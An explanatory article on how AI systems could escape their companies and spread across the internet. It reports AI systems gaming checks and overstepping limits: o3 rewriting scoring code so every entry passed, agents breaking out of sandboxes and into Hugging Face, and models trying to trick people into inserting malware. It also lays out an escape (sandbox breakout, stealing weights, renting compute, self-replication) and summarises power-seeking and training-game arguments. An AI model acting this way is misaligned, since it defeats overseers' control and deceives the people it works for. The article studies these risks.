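# AI systems escaping their companies and taking over computers across the internet

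## What it means for an AI to leave the company that runs it

In AI safety research, an AI escape happens when an AI model starts running on computers that its company does not control and can keep running there. Researchers also call this self-exfiltration. People usually imagine a larger scenario, in which the escaped model gets money and more machines, copies itself across them and survives every attempt to delete it. Nobody has publicly documented such a case outside a test. The idea is decades old, but it became ordinary news in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. The Associated Press reported his warning in *Worries about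 an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), along with some experts' view that the idea is far-fetched.

Whether an AI could do this and whether it would are separate questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) separates them in its discussion of loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. Its two conditions for loss of control are capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way. A model might have either without the other. A third question is whether leaving the company is the most likely way for people to lose control of an AI.

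### Weights, chips and the off switch

An AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. To run the model, somebody has to load the file into the memory of suitable chips, which do the arithmetic for every word it produces. This processing power is called compute, and a large model needs a lot of it. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte. One H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick for compute, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single running copy would need at least 13 of them. A hijacked laptop could not run a model this size at a useful speed.

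A company that keeps its model's weights private sells access to the model without giving customers the weights file. Customers send text to the company's servers, which compute a reply and send it back. Every copy of the model runs on machines the company owns or rents, so the company can normally switch the model off for everyone. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. The model's maker cannot recall downloaded copies, and only whoever runs the computer a copy is on can turn that copy off.

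### Agents and sandboxes

Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits, an agent takes actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, adapt as it works through tasks with many uncertain steps, and interact with its environment, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. The model itself still only produces text. A program around it, called the scaffold or harness, reads that text, carries out any command it contains, feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times on one task.

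Much of an agent's usefulness and danger comes from access to a terminal, the window where programmers type commands to a computer. An agent with a terminal might delete a database or post passwords online because it misunderstood the task or read a web page where someone had planted malicious instructions. Operators therefore often confine agents to a sandbox. *ai escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean*, an explanation for non-programmers on the forum LessWrong, describes a sandbox as a virtual computer where the agent sees only the files on that computer and the operator can restrict which websites it reaches. An agent breaks out when it finds a way to act on systems beyond those limits. The post attributes much of the public confusion to the word "escape", which many people take to mean that a model has copied itself to other servers and is running there independently.

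The layout of the machines shows why those are different events. According to Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, from a group that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems in check, an agent almost surely depends on three logically separate computers, which are probably separate physical machines as well:

- the inference server, which runs the model and returns its replies;
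- the scaffold server, which keeps the loop going;
- the execution server, where the agent runs its code.

The sandbox confines what happens on the execution server. An agent that breaks out of it may reach the internet and still have no access to the weights.

Commenters made this point in *but have the weights left the server*, a LessWrong discussion that followed the Hugging Face attack. One added that AI companies work hard to protect the inference server, including by limiting how much data can flow out of it. These limits matter because the file is so large. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. But one participant who assumed that OpenAI separates its machines in this way admitted that it was a guess, and the original post argues that after every breakout the company should have to show that no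 copy is running elsewhere. That seems fair, because although the layout makes an escape much harder than a breakout, outsiders cannot see whether a given company has followed it.

Another commenter raised a halfway case, in which the harness, a small program, leaves without the weights. It would run on an outside machine and use stolen credentials to send requests to the model, which would still be on the company's inference server. The company could stop the agent by canceling the credentials, but only if it noticed the misuse.

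### The five steps of an escape

For the full scenario to happen, the system must stop treating its operator's instructions as binding, get out of its environment, obtain machines or money, run and copy itself on machines outside the company, and survive attempts to remove it.

An AI can stop being bound by its instructions while still pursuing the task it was given. In 2025 the testing organisation METR described a case in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a program to generate entries for a coding competition. The model altered the scoring code so that every entry counted as a success. It was still pursuing the score, but it had overridden a limit that its operators took for granted. People disagree about what to call this. In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom discusses an article whose headline denied that OpenAI's models had gone "rogue", and Vishal Misra,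 a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". The label hardly matters for getting out of a sandbox, because an agent that ignores a boundary to complete its assigned task is just as far outside it as one that rebels. It matters more later, because an agent that broke rules to pass a test has no obvious reason to keep itself running for months after the test is over.

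To get out of its environment, an agent needs a flaw in the sandbox, a working password or a person it can deceive. It also needs monitoring to be slow or absent, because an operator who sees the breakout in time can shut it down.

The system also needs outside hardware to run on. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, told the Associated Press that a system pursuing its goal could contact a cloud provider and arrange to run there. He said nobody would then turn it off, because either the system would be paying for the service or the people paying would not know it was there. The system would need money and an account that passes the provider's checks to rent hardware, or it would have to break into machines with the right chips. Aguirre expects a system that got this far to spread by hacking more hardware or by finding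 money, such as Bitcoin.

To run there, the system needs its own weights, so it has to copy about a terabyte off the guarded inference server without being noticed. It also has to install the software that serves the model and fix whatever goes wrong. Researchers call this self-replication when the system does all of it without human help. Each further copy needs another set of chips, but the system doesn't have to steal the weights from the company again, because the first outside copy already has them.

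An escaped system's survival depends as much on the people hunting it as on the system itself. Cloud providers close accounts, owners wipe infected machines, and banks freeze payments. A model that ran on a rented server for a weekend before the provider deleted it would have managed everything except survival. It would not meet the definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use, because regaining control would have been easy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" in that definition. It adds that even cases where regaining control is impossible would vary in severity and would not always end in catastrophe.

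An escape attempt fails if any step fails, so its chance of success depends heavily on the odds at each step. If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole attempt would have about a 3 per cent chance. At 90 per cent per step, it would have a 59 per cent chance. The odds at each step probably rise together, because escaping a sandbox takes much the same skill as breaking into a data centre. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If one agent run in 100,000 led to an escape, and a company made 100,000 independent runs a day, the chance of at least one escape on the first day would be 63 per cent. People can also reduce the number of steps the model has to complete. A thief who steals the weights and runs them carelessly has done the hardest part for it.

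An escape is also neither necessary nor sufficient for people to lose control of things they care about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most writing on the subject for never defining control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. By that standard, many people lost some control when a faulty security update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in 2024, even though the software had no aims. The definition may be too broad for deciding when to sound an alarm, but it shows why the number of escaped models would be a poor measure of the danger.

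### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping, infiltrating

News reports in 2026 used "rogue AI" for several different things. In his October 2026 essay *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut sorts them into four types. Sourbut warns that without these distinctions, people misunderstand each other and overreact to some events while dismissing others.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computer, by technical means or trickery, and criminals do it every day. Sourbut puts the yearly damage from cyberattacks at trillions of dollars but considers the problem largely manageable, because defenders find and patch many flaws as soon as attackers find them. An AI whose operator has given it internet access can attempt a break-in without leaving any sandbox. It can also target people instead of machines. Transformer's *What the latest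 rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source software project.

In a breakout, an agent leaves its sandbox while the model's weights stay on the company's machines. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents broke out of one company and into another. In a full escape, the model itself runs beyond the company's reach. In insider infiltration, the AI stays inside the company and works against it, for instance through unsanctioned copies on the company's own computers. Such copies are one form of what Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* calls a "rogue deployment".

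Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". Sourbut deliberately left aside why AI systems go rogue, so the essay's types describe only where a system has got to, regardless of its goals.

A worm, which is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, belongs in none of these categories if a person released it and it is doing what that person built it to do. A modern worm might well carry a language model to help it break into computers, and it could look just like an escaped AI to the owner of an infected machine. A successful worm is good evidence that software can spread and survive, but it is no evidence that a company's own model would set out to do so.

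### Three meanings of "default"

People who worry about escape often call it the default outcome for a capable AI. They can mean at least three things by this.

The claim that AI systems will escape can mean three things. The first is that they will escape if nobody takes precautions. This can be true even if precautions prevent every escape, just as milk left on a hot stove boils over unless somebody is watching it. The second is that escape is the most likely outcome, all things considered. Defending this claim requires forecasting what companies and governments will do as well as how AI systems will behave. The third is that a system will escape once it is capable enough. This claim gives no date, and in its strongest form it holds whatever precautions people take, since a sufficiently capable system would get round them.

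Escape can be the default in one of these three senses without being the default in the others. It could be what happens without precautions and still be improbable, if companies guard their weights well. Even if escape is certain above some level of capability, it will never occur if nobody builds a system that reaches that level. The same evidence can also affect the claims differently. If a capable model had every opportunity to leave and stayed, that would count against the claim about precautions. It would count much less against the claim about a threshold, because defenders of that claim can always reply that the model was not capable enough yet. Unless they say in advance how capable is enough, only an escape could settle the matter. The sections that follow state which sense of "default" is meant wherever the difference affects the argument.

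## 1980s to 2022: how escape came to be seen as the default

A program does not have to be intelligent to spread across other people's computers. In the early 1970s, an engineer at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, which moved itself between machines on the Arpanet, the predecessor of the internet. A later version sometimes copied itself as well, and a companion program called Reaper searched for the copies and logged them out. These programs spread because someone had written them to do so. The main reason people call escape the default is an argument, made more than 30 years later, that a capable AI would spread even if nobody had programmed it to.

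### The Xerox worms and the Morris worm

The first programs called "worms" ran at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which had more than 100 Alto computers on one network. Many were idle at night, and two of the centre's researchers wanted to use them for large computations. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how they did it. A worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine. To find free machines, a segment sent a query to each network address in turn. An idle machine replied that it was free, accepted a request to restart over the network, and loaded the worm's program from the segment that had contacted it. The segments also sent each other regular status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others started a replacement.

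The worms depended on cooperation because nobody could take control of an Alto away from a program already running on it. A machine had to accept the worm, and its user could reclaim the machine at any time by restarting it. The simplest worm only kept itself running. Others displayed a daily cartoon on screens around the building, telephoned people at a set time as an alarm clock, or tested the network's hardware from as many as 120 machines at once.

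One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found dozens of machines dead. Whenever somebody restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again, and some of the machines were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment failed at once and the worm kept trying to add more. They had built in an emergency stop in case something like this happened, a packet of data that made every segment halt. Sending it stopped the worm, but left 100 dead machines around the building. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set limit. After this test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

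Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the internet had about 60,000 machines. It spread without anybody's permission, exploiting a flaw in a program that looked up information about users and a debugging feature that let mail software run commands sent to it in place of an address. It also guessed passwords, using a list of 432 words and then the computer's own dictionary, and followed links between machines that trusted each other's users. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), cites estimates that it reached 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 per cent of the internet, although it could run on only two kinds of computer.

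Most of the disruption came from a design choice that let copies of the worm pile up. A copy normally checked whether another was already on the machine, and if so, one of the two would eventually quit. One copy in seven skipped the check and never quit, so copies accumulated until some machines could do nothing else. People stopped the worm by analysing its code. A group at Berkeley worked out interim steps to halt it less than 12 hours after its discovery. By the next evening, researchers at Purdue had found a simple way to block it, and the Berkeley group had posted patches for all the flaws. The advice travelled slowly, partly because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried it, but most machines were back online by 8 November. The last recorded infection attempts were in early December. A court convicted Morris of a felony and sentenced him to three years' probation,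 400 hours of community service and a fine.

The Xerox and Morris worms spread because people designed them to, and they could do so easily partly because they were small. The piece of the Morris worm that first landed on a new computer was 99 lines of code, whereas an escaped model might have to move a terabyte and find a dozen or more specialised chips for every copy. But the Morris worm had a fixed set of ways to break in, and it could not find new ones once people had patched the holes it used. Researchers have since put language models into worms to remove that limit.

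### Omohundro's chess machine

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI could acquire a motive to escape as a by-product of almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he called such by-products drives and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition describes what happens without precautions and leaves open how hard it would be to take them.

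In a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro used the example of a robot that plays chess (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, transcript). He said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He reasoned from a definition of an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A robot that is off plays no chess, so being off is a very bad outcome by its own standards. More computing power would improve its play. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro wrote that if the robot learns about the internet, it has a reason to break into the machines there and run chess programs on them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on the same site, adds that the robot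 would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and that a system has a reason to scatter copies of itself because losing any one copy then matters less.

Few real systems look as single-minded as this robot, but Omohundro used economics to argue that a system able to rewrite itself would become so. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel, and other people can exploit the inconsistency for money. The system would remove such weaknesses, he argued, until it behaved as if it were maximising a single quantity, which economists call utility.

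This seems to me the weakest part of the case, and it troubled at least one sympathetic reader.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. Consistency also doesn't limit what an agent can prefer. A system that always prefers to finish its assigned task and then stop is as rational as one that always prefers to play more chess.

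Omohundro doubted that barriers could stop a capable AI system from improving itself. He argued that the system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, and he called preventing self-improvement "a hopeless task." This is a stronger claim than saying that drives appear unless somebody counteracts them, because it implies that some ways of counteracting them will fail against a clever enough system. He put his hopes in building human values into the system from the start.

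### Bostrom's version, and the argument in full

Bostrom defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system might have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals help achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because an agent can have good reasons to pursue these goals without any urge to do so, as most people do when they file a tax return.

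Bostrom's claim about survival is narrower than Omohundro's. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving. But if software can copy itself, the survival of any one copy may not matter much, as long as something with the same goal continues. He allowed two exceptions to his claim about resources: agents that lack easy ways of getting or using them, and agents competing with others of similar power. Both exceptions could easily apply to a newly escaped model, which would have to pay for or steal every chip while security teams hunted it. His strongest conclusions concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals. The 2012 paper already mentions that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined that possibility with the two theses and concluded that existential catastrophe was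 a plausible default outcome.

Applied to a company's model, the argument runs like this:

1. A company builds an AI system that makes plans to achieve some goal and carries out whichever plan serves the goal best.
2. More compute and more time would help the system achieve the goal.
3. On the company's machines, the system gets only the compute the company allows it, and the company can switch it off or retrain it.
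4. The system knows this, and has the skill to get out and run elsewhere with more compute or less risk of interference.
5. Nobody has given the system an aim that rules out leaving, or set up a safeguard that makes leaving cost more than it gains.
6. Therefore it leaves and takes compute.

If "default" in premise 5 just means "supposing nobody has taken precautions", the conclusion follows almost automatically, and the practical lesson is that companies should take some. Showing that escape is probable would also require evidence that companies will neglect the precautions or get them wrong, and showing that it is inevitable would require evidence that no precautions could work. The argument only requires the AI to be indifferent to the company's authority, not hostile.

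The other premises assume more than they seem to. Premise 1 describes a maximiser, which a trained model may not be, and premise 2 excludes goals that are easy to finish. Premise 4 combines skill with self-knowledge. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats self-knowledge as a separate precondition, requiring that some systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use.

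### A theorem about shutdown

For years the claim that most goals favour self-preservation rested on examples like the chess robot. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They used a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward.

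A hypothetical robot must settle permanently in one of four states: switched off, or switched on in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the final state matters. If each state is equally likely to carry the highest reward, three-quarters of possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With 1,000 final states, one of them off, the share would be 99.9 per cent.

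The proof compares each reward function with rearranged versions of itself, so it does not need to assume that all goals are equally likely. For example, the rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the robot's four states in 24 ways, and the off state gets the 10 in only six of them. The same count holds for any four different numbers. Turner and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where being eaten leads to a "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes reachable. For most ways of assigning rewards to those outcomes, the best policy avoids dying immediately.

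"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as roughly the average reward an agent could obtain from a given position across many possible goals. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of one-half, and being able to choose between two states raises that to two-thirds, because the agent will pick the better one. Keeping options open therefore tends to increase power in this sense.

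The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings. The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the off state is split into three, according to whether the robot left the kitchen clean, half clean or dirty, then the robot is off in three of the six final states, and staying on is optimal for only half of goals. The robot can also avoid shutdown without escaping, since the kitchen, the hall and the garden may all belong to the company. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they include an environment in which seeking power is not the best route to most goals.

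The largest gap is that counting possible goals doesn't predict which goal a real model will have. AI companies train models on examples and ratings chosen to make them useful, rather than drawing goals at random. If the training works, it should produce the sort of goal that is rare under the theorem. Turner and colleagues raise this point, but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, went further and argued that a model trained with rewards need not end up pursuing reward. Rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them, which leaves open what the model will pursue, if anything.

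### Cotra on how training could go wrong

People who find the argument convincing usually reply that training may miss its target. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued this in a podcast interview, MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*. He said nobody at Google is dumb enough to tell an AI to make paperclips. He worries that it is technically difficult to give an AI a particular goal and have it keep that goal, so it does something effectively random instead. The difficulty may be real, but training that misses its target doesn't necessarily produce random behavior. A model trained for years to be helpful could end up slightly too eager to please, which is a very different flaw from an obsession with paperclips.

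In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a more specific account of how training could go wrong. Her essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes an imaginary company, Magma, training a model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict large amounts of data. People then give it many kinds of computer work and rate the results, and training reinforces whatever earns high ratings.

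Raters sometimes mistakenly prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, or reward a result that only looks right. A model that is always honest will therefore score a little lower than one that works out what the raters will approve of and supplies it, a strategy Cotra calls "playing the training game". When raters catch Alex cheating and mark it down, they may teach it to stop cheating or to cheat only when they won't notice, and its ratings look much the same in both cases.

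Alex has good reason to behave well while people can check its work. The company then puts many copies to work on research that moves faster than people can follow. If Alex wants high ratings, it could now secure them permanently by taking control of the computers that record them. If training has given it some other aim, people who can retrain it are still an obstacle. Cotra concludes that the copies would probably take over. They would already be inside the company with access to its compute, so they might not need to escape first.

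Cotra explicitly assumed that companies race to build such systems, that this kind of training is enough to produce them, and that safety work does little more than make the model behave well in everyday situations. Her argument is therefore about what happens without precautions. Turner's essay challenges the claim that rewarding a model for high ratings makes it want high ratings. If honest work earns most of Alex's rewards, training might just as well produce a habit of honest work. Neither essay could settle by argument which of these happens, because it is an empirical question about trained models.

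### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of the whole scenario. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides it into six premises about the world by 2070. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running total |
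|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
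| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith accepted that suitably intelligent, planning agents would by default have reasons to gain and keep power. He still put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 per cent, because people might not build such systems, might build them well, or might correct the failures before they spread. The figure of 14 per cent after his fourth premise is more relevant to escape than his final 5 per cent, but it is an imprecise guide because an escape could do far less than $1 trillion of damage, and a system could do that much damage without leaving its owner's servers.

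Carlsmith described his original figure as "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five estimates raises the total from 5 to 12 per cent. The exercise is useful because it shows where people disagree. For example, a critic who thinks training will mostly work can assign a low probability to the third premise and accept the rest.

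### Limited aims and lawful means

Bostrom argued that an agent could have a use for extra resources even after finishing its task. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, for example, could use them to recheck the count endlessly. He added the condition that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent, but an escape attempt is risky. If the agent is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded, more checking can raise its chance of success by at most a tenth of a percentage point. It therefore does better to stay where it is if there is even a 1 per cent chance that its operators will catch it escaping and scrap the paperclips.

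Deadlines have a similar effect. A system whose goal is to deliver a report by Friday has a reason to keep running until Friday, but not the following year. This is a strong objection to the claim that almost any goal leads to escape. It is less reassuring about systems that companies give open-ended goals, such as increasing profits, because more resources always help with those.

An AI can also get useful resources lawfully. Most people want more money, but few rob banks, partly because they think it's wrong and partly because they expect to get caught. An AI that needs more compute can ask for it, and a company that profits from the AI's work has good reason to agree. Bostrom accepted that cooperation might sometimes be the best way for a system to pursue its goal, but he worried that it would last only as long as the circumstances that favoured it. If a system whose goal was to calculate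 pi came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from working with it, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". This is a fair warning about a system with no scruples, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI will usually gain more by leaving than by staying.

### Gallow's objection and a partial answer

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned whether instrumental convergence holds even when goals are random. He used decision theory to work out which choices a perfectly rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to make. Random desires are as likely to favour a world in which the agent no longer exists as one in which it does, so there is no general reason to expect such an agent to protect itself. Gallow did find that the agent would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present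 desires, and that allow it more choices later. He found no comparable tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

These tendencies give a system reasons both for and against escape. An escaped model might have more choices later, and it could protect its desires from retraining. But an escape attempt leaves a great deal to chance, because failure could mean deletion or retraining. Whether the reasons for escape outweigh the reasons against it depends on the odds of success and on what the system wants, but instrumental convergence was appealing because it seemed to let people predict a system's behavior without knowing what it wants.

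In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, concluded that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thought the claim may have limited value for prediction, because without knowing an agent's goals one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. He argued that it is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the argument is less useful for predicting what a model would do if it could at best hold on to a few rented servers than if it could overpower anybody who tried to remove it.

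## Whether an AI would respect a company: the comparison with humans and bees

According to the argument from instrumental goals, an AI would treat a company's authority as just another fact to plan around. A comparison with beekeeping makes this easier to believe. A honeybee colony has a complicated social order. One queen lays nearly all the eggs, workers clean, nurse, build and forage, and guards turn away strangers at the entrance. Beekeepers know this but don't consider themselves bound by it. They move hives, replace old queens, split colonies in two, and take the honey without wondering whether it belongs to the bees. On this view, an AI as far above people as people are above bees would give no more thought to whether a company owns it or whose servers it uses.

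The comparison combines four claims: that the AI is vastly more capable than the people who run it, that it shares no rules with them, that they cannot bargain with it, and that it disregards them out of indifference rather than hostility. Any of these could be wrong even if the others are right.

### What beekeepers do with a colony's order

A beekeeper who ignored how a colony works would soon have no bees. Workers often kill a strange queen, so the beekeeper usually puts a new one in a small cage plugged with sugar candy. The workers take a few days to eat through the candy, and by then they are used to her scent. Foragers remember where their hive stood, and if somebody moves it 20 metres, many of them fly back to the empty spot. Splitting a colony in two works only if each half has a queen, or eggs and young larvae from which the workers can raise one. A beekeeper in a cold climate who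 takes all the honey in autumn has to feed the colony sugar, or it may be dead by spring.

Beekeepers go to this trouble mostly for the honey, much as a carpenter works with the grain to avoid splitting the wood. But for centuries many European beekeepers kept bees in straw baskets and killed whole colonies with burning sulphur to get at the comb. In 1852 the American clergyman Lorenzo Langstroth patented a hive with removable frames, which let beekeepers harvest honey without killing the colony. Beekeepers treated bees better once they had more skill, because a live colony was now worth more to them than a dead one.

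The same reasoning may apply to an AI far stronger than people. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. If it expects to keep taking from people for a long time, it does better to take some of what they produce than to take everything. Suppose a bee colony makes 30 kilograms of honey a year and dies if the beekeeper takes more than half. Taking everything yields 30 kilograms once. Taking half yields 15 kilograms every year, which is better for a beekeeper who values next year's honey more than half as much as this year's.

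Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, adds two other checks. If people can move between several such AIs, one that takes too much will lose its producers to a rival. Even an AI with no lasting interest in people cannot steal what they haven't made yet, so they can threaten to produce only enough to live on unless it pays in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI cares little about the future.

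This offers some reassurance about survival, but little about obedience. An AI of this kind might keep a chip maker's contracts, payroll and managers in good order because that is how chips get made. To observers, this might look just like respect, but the chip maker would still have no authority over the AI.

### How large the gap would have to be

A big enough gap in ability might undermine a company's authority even over an AI that wanted to respect it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, supposes that ants had somehow got humans to serve the ants' interests as the ants understood them. He asks what the ants could usefully tell the humans to do, leaving aside whether the humans would obey, and answers with seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

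In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because no ant could have thought to ask for that, and when colonies start dying they do not know what to do. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm millions of them and release them beside the colonies to have more to kill. In the next three, the humans are under tighter restrictions. In the third, they may study disease but may act only on their old tasks, so they identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. In the fourth, they may only pass on information, and they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. In the fifth, they may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop a fungicide.

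The last two give the humans much more freedom. In one, the ant hill is sacred and humans may change anything except it, so they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants on one planet. In the other, a council debates what the ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides to send some ants into space at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster.

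Conitzer thinks people might be in the ants' position with a superintelligent AI, because it would have options that human concepts describe poorly. A company could forbid its AI to copy its weights to outside computers, and the AI could comply while doing something with the same effect that nobody at the company could have imagined. He admits the analogy does not hold in some ways, since ants did not create humans, and he assumes that people will not enhance their own minds. He also suspects many researchers who work on controlling AI have a weaker system in mind, one that might be far faster than people or better at engineering, yet understand less than people do in other respects.

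That weaker system is probably more relevant to escape. To leave, a model would need to be very good at breaking into computers and getting money, but it could do both with a fairly ordinary understanding of the world. The gap between such a model and its company would be more like the one between a talented fraudster and a bank than the one between people and bees. A fraudster doesn't need to be a superior form of life to ignore a bank's property rights, so a model might disregard a company long before the bee comparison applied. But a bank also has ways of dealing with fraudsters that bees don't have with beekeepers.

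### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would bargain with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks they have the reason wrong. She argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or checking walls for leaks. Nobody can force ants to do this work, and killing them would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs.

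She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and guesses that $5 would be enough to attract them. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass in a few weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh less than that, so the ants could keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, compared with around $35 an hour for a human cleaner.

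People and ants never make this deal because neither can propose it to the other. To trade, each side must be able to do something the other values, say so, and remember and keep its promises. Ants may lack the language, the memory and even the concepts for this. Both sides would gain if people could give ants even a crude message, such as that they will get a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the house and be killed if they stay. Beekeeping looks a little more like trade, because the bees get a weatherproof box and treatment for parasites in return for their honey, but they never agreed to these terms and cannot hold the beekeeper to them.

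An AI can talk to people, so it doesn't face the main obstacle to people trading with ants. Grace expects some readers to reply that the AI's thoughts will be as far beyond people as human thoughts are beyond ants. She answers that a useful deal needs only a few shared concepts, and that "go over there and we won't kill you" needs hardly any. She concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to people, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas an AI might be able to do everything a person can. But she sees no reason for this to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and people might remain useful for a range of niche tasks for some time.

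Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has a different explanation. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he said that people don't trade with ants or rabbits because they don't need anything from the animals' economy. If he is right, being able to talk will protect people only as long as they have something to offer. The history of farm horses supports his view, because horses could follow commands and American farmers still got rid of most of them once tractors did the work more cheaply. But horses couldn't negotiate, own land or vote, so their history is an imperfect guide to what would happen to people.

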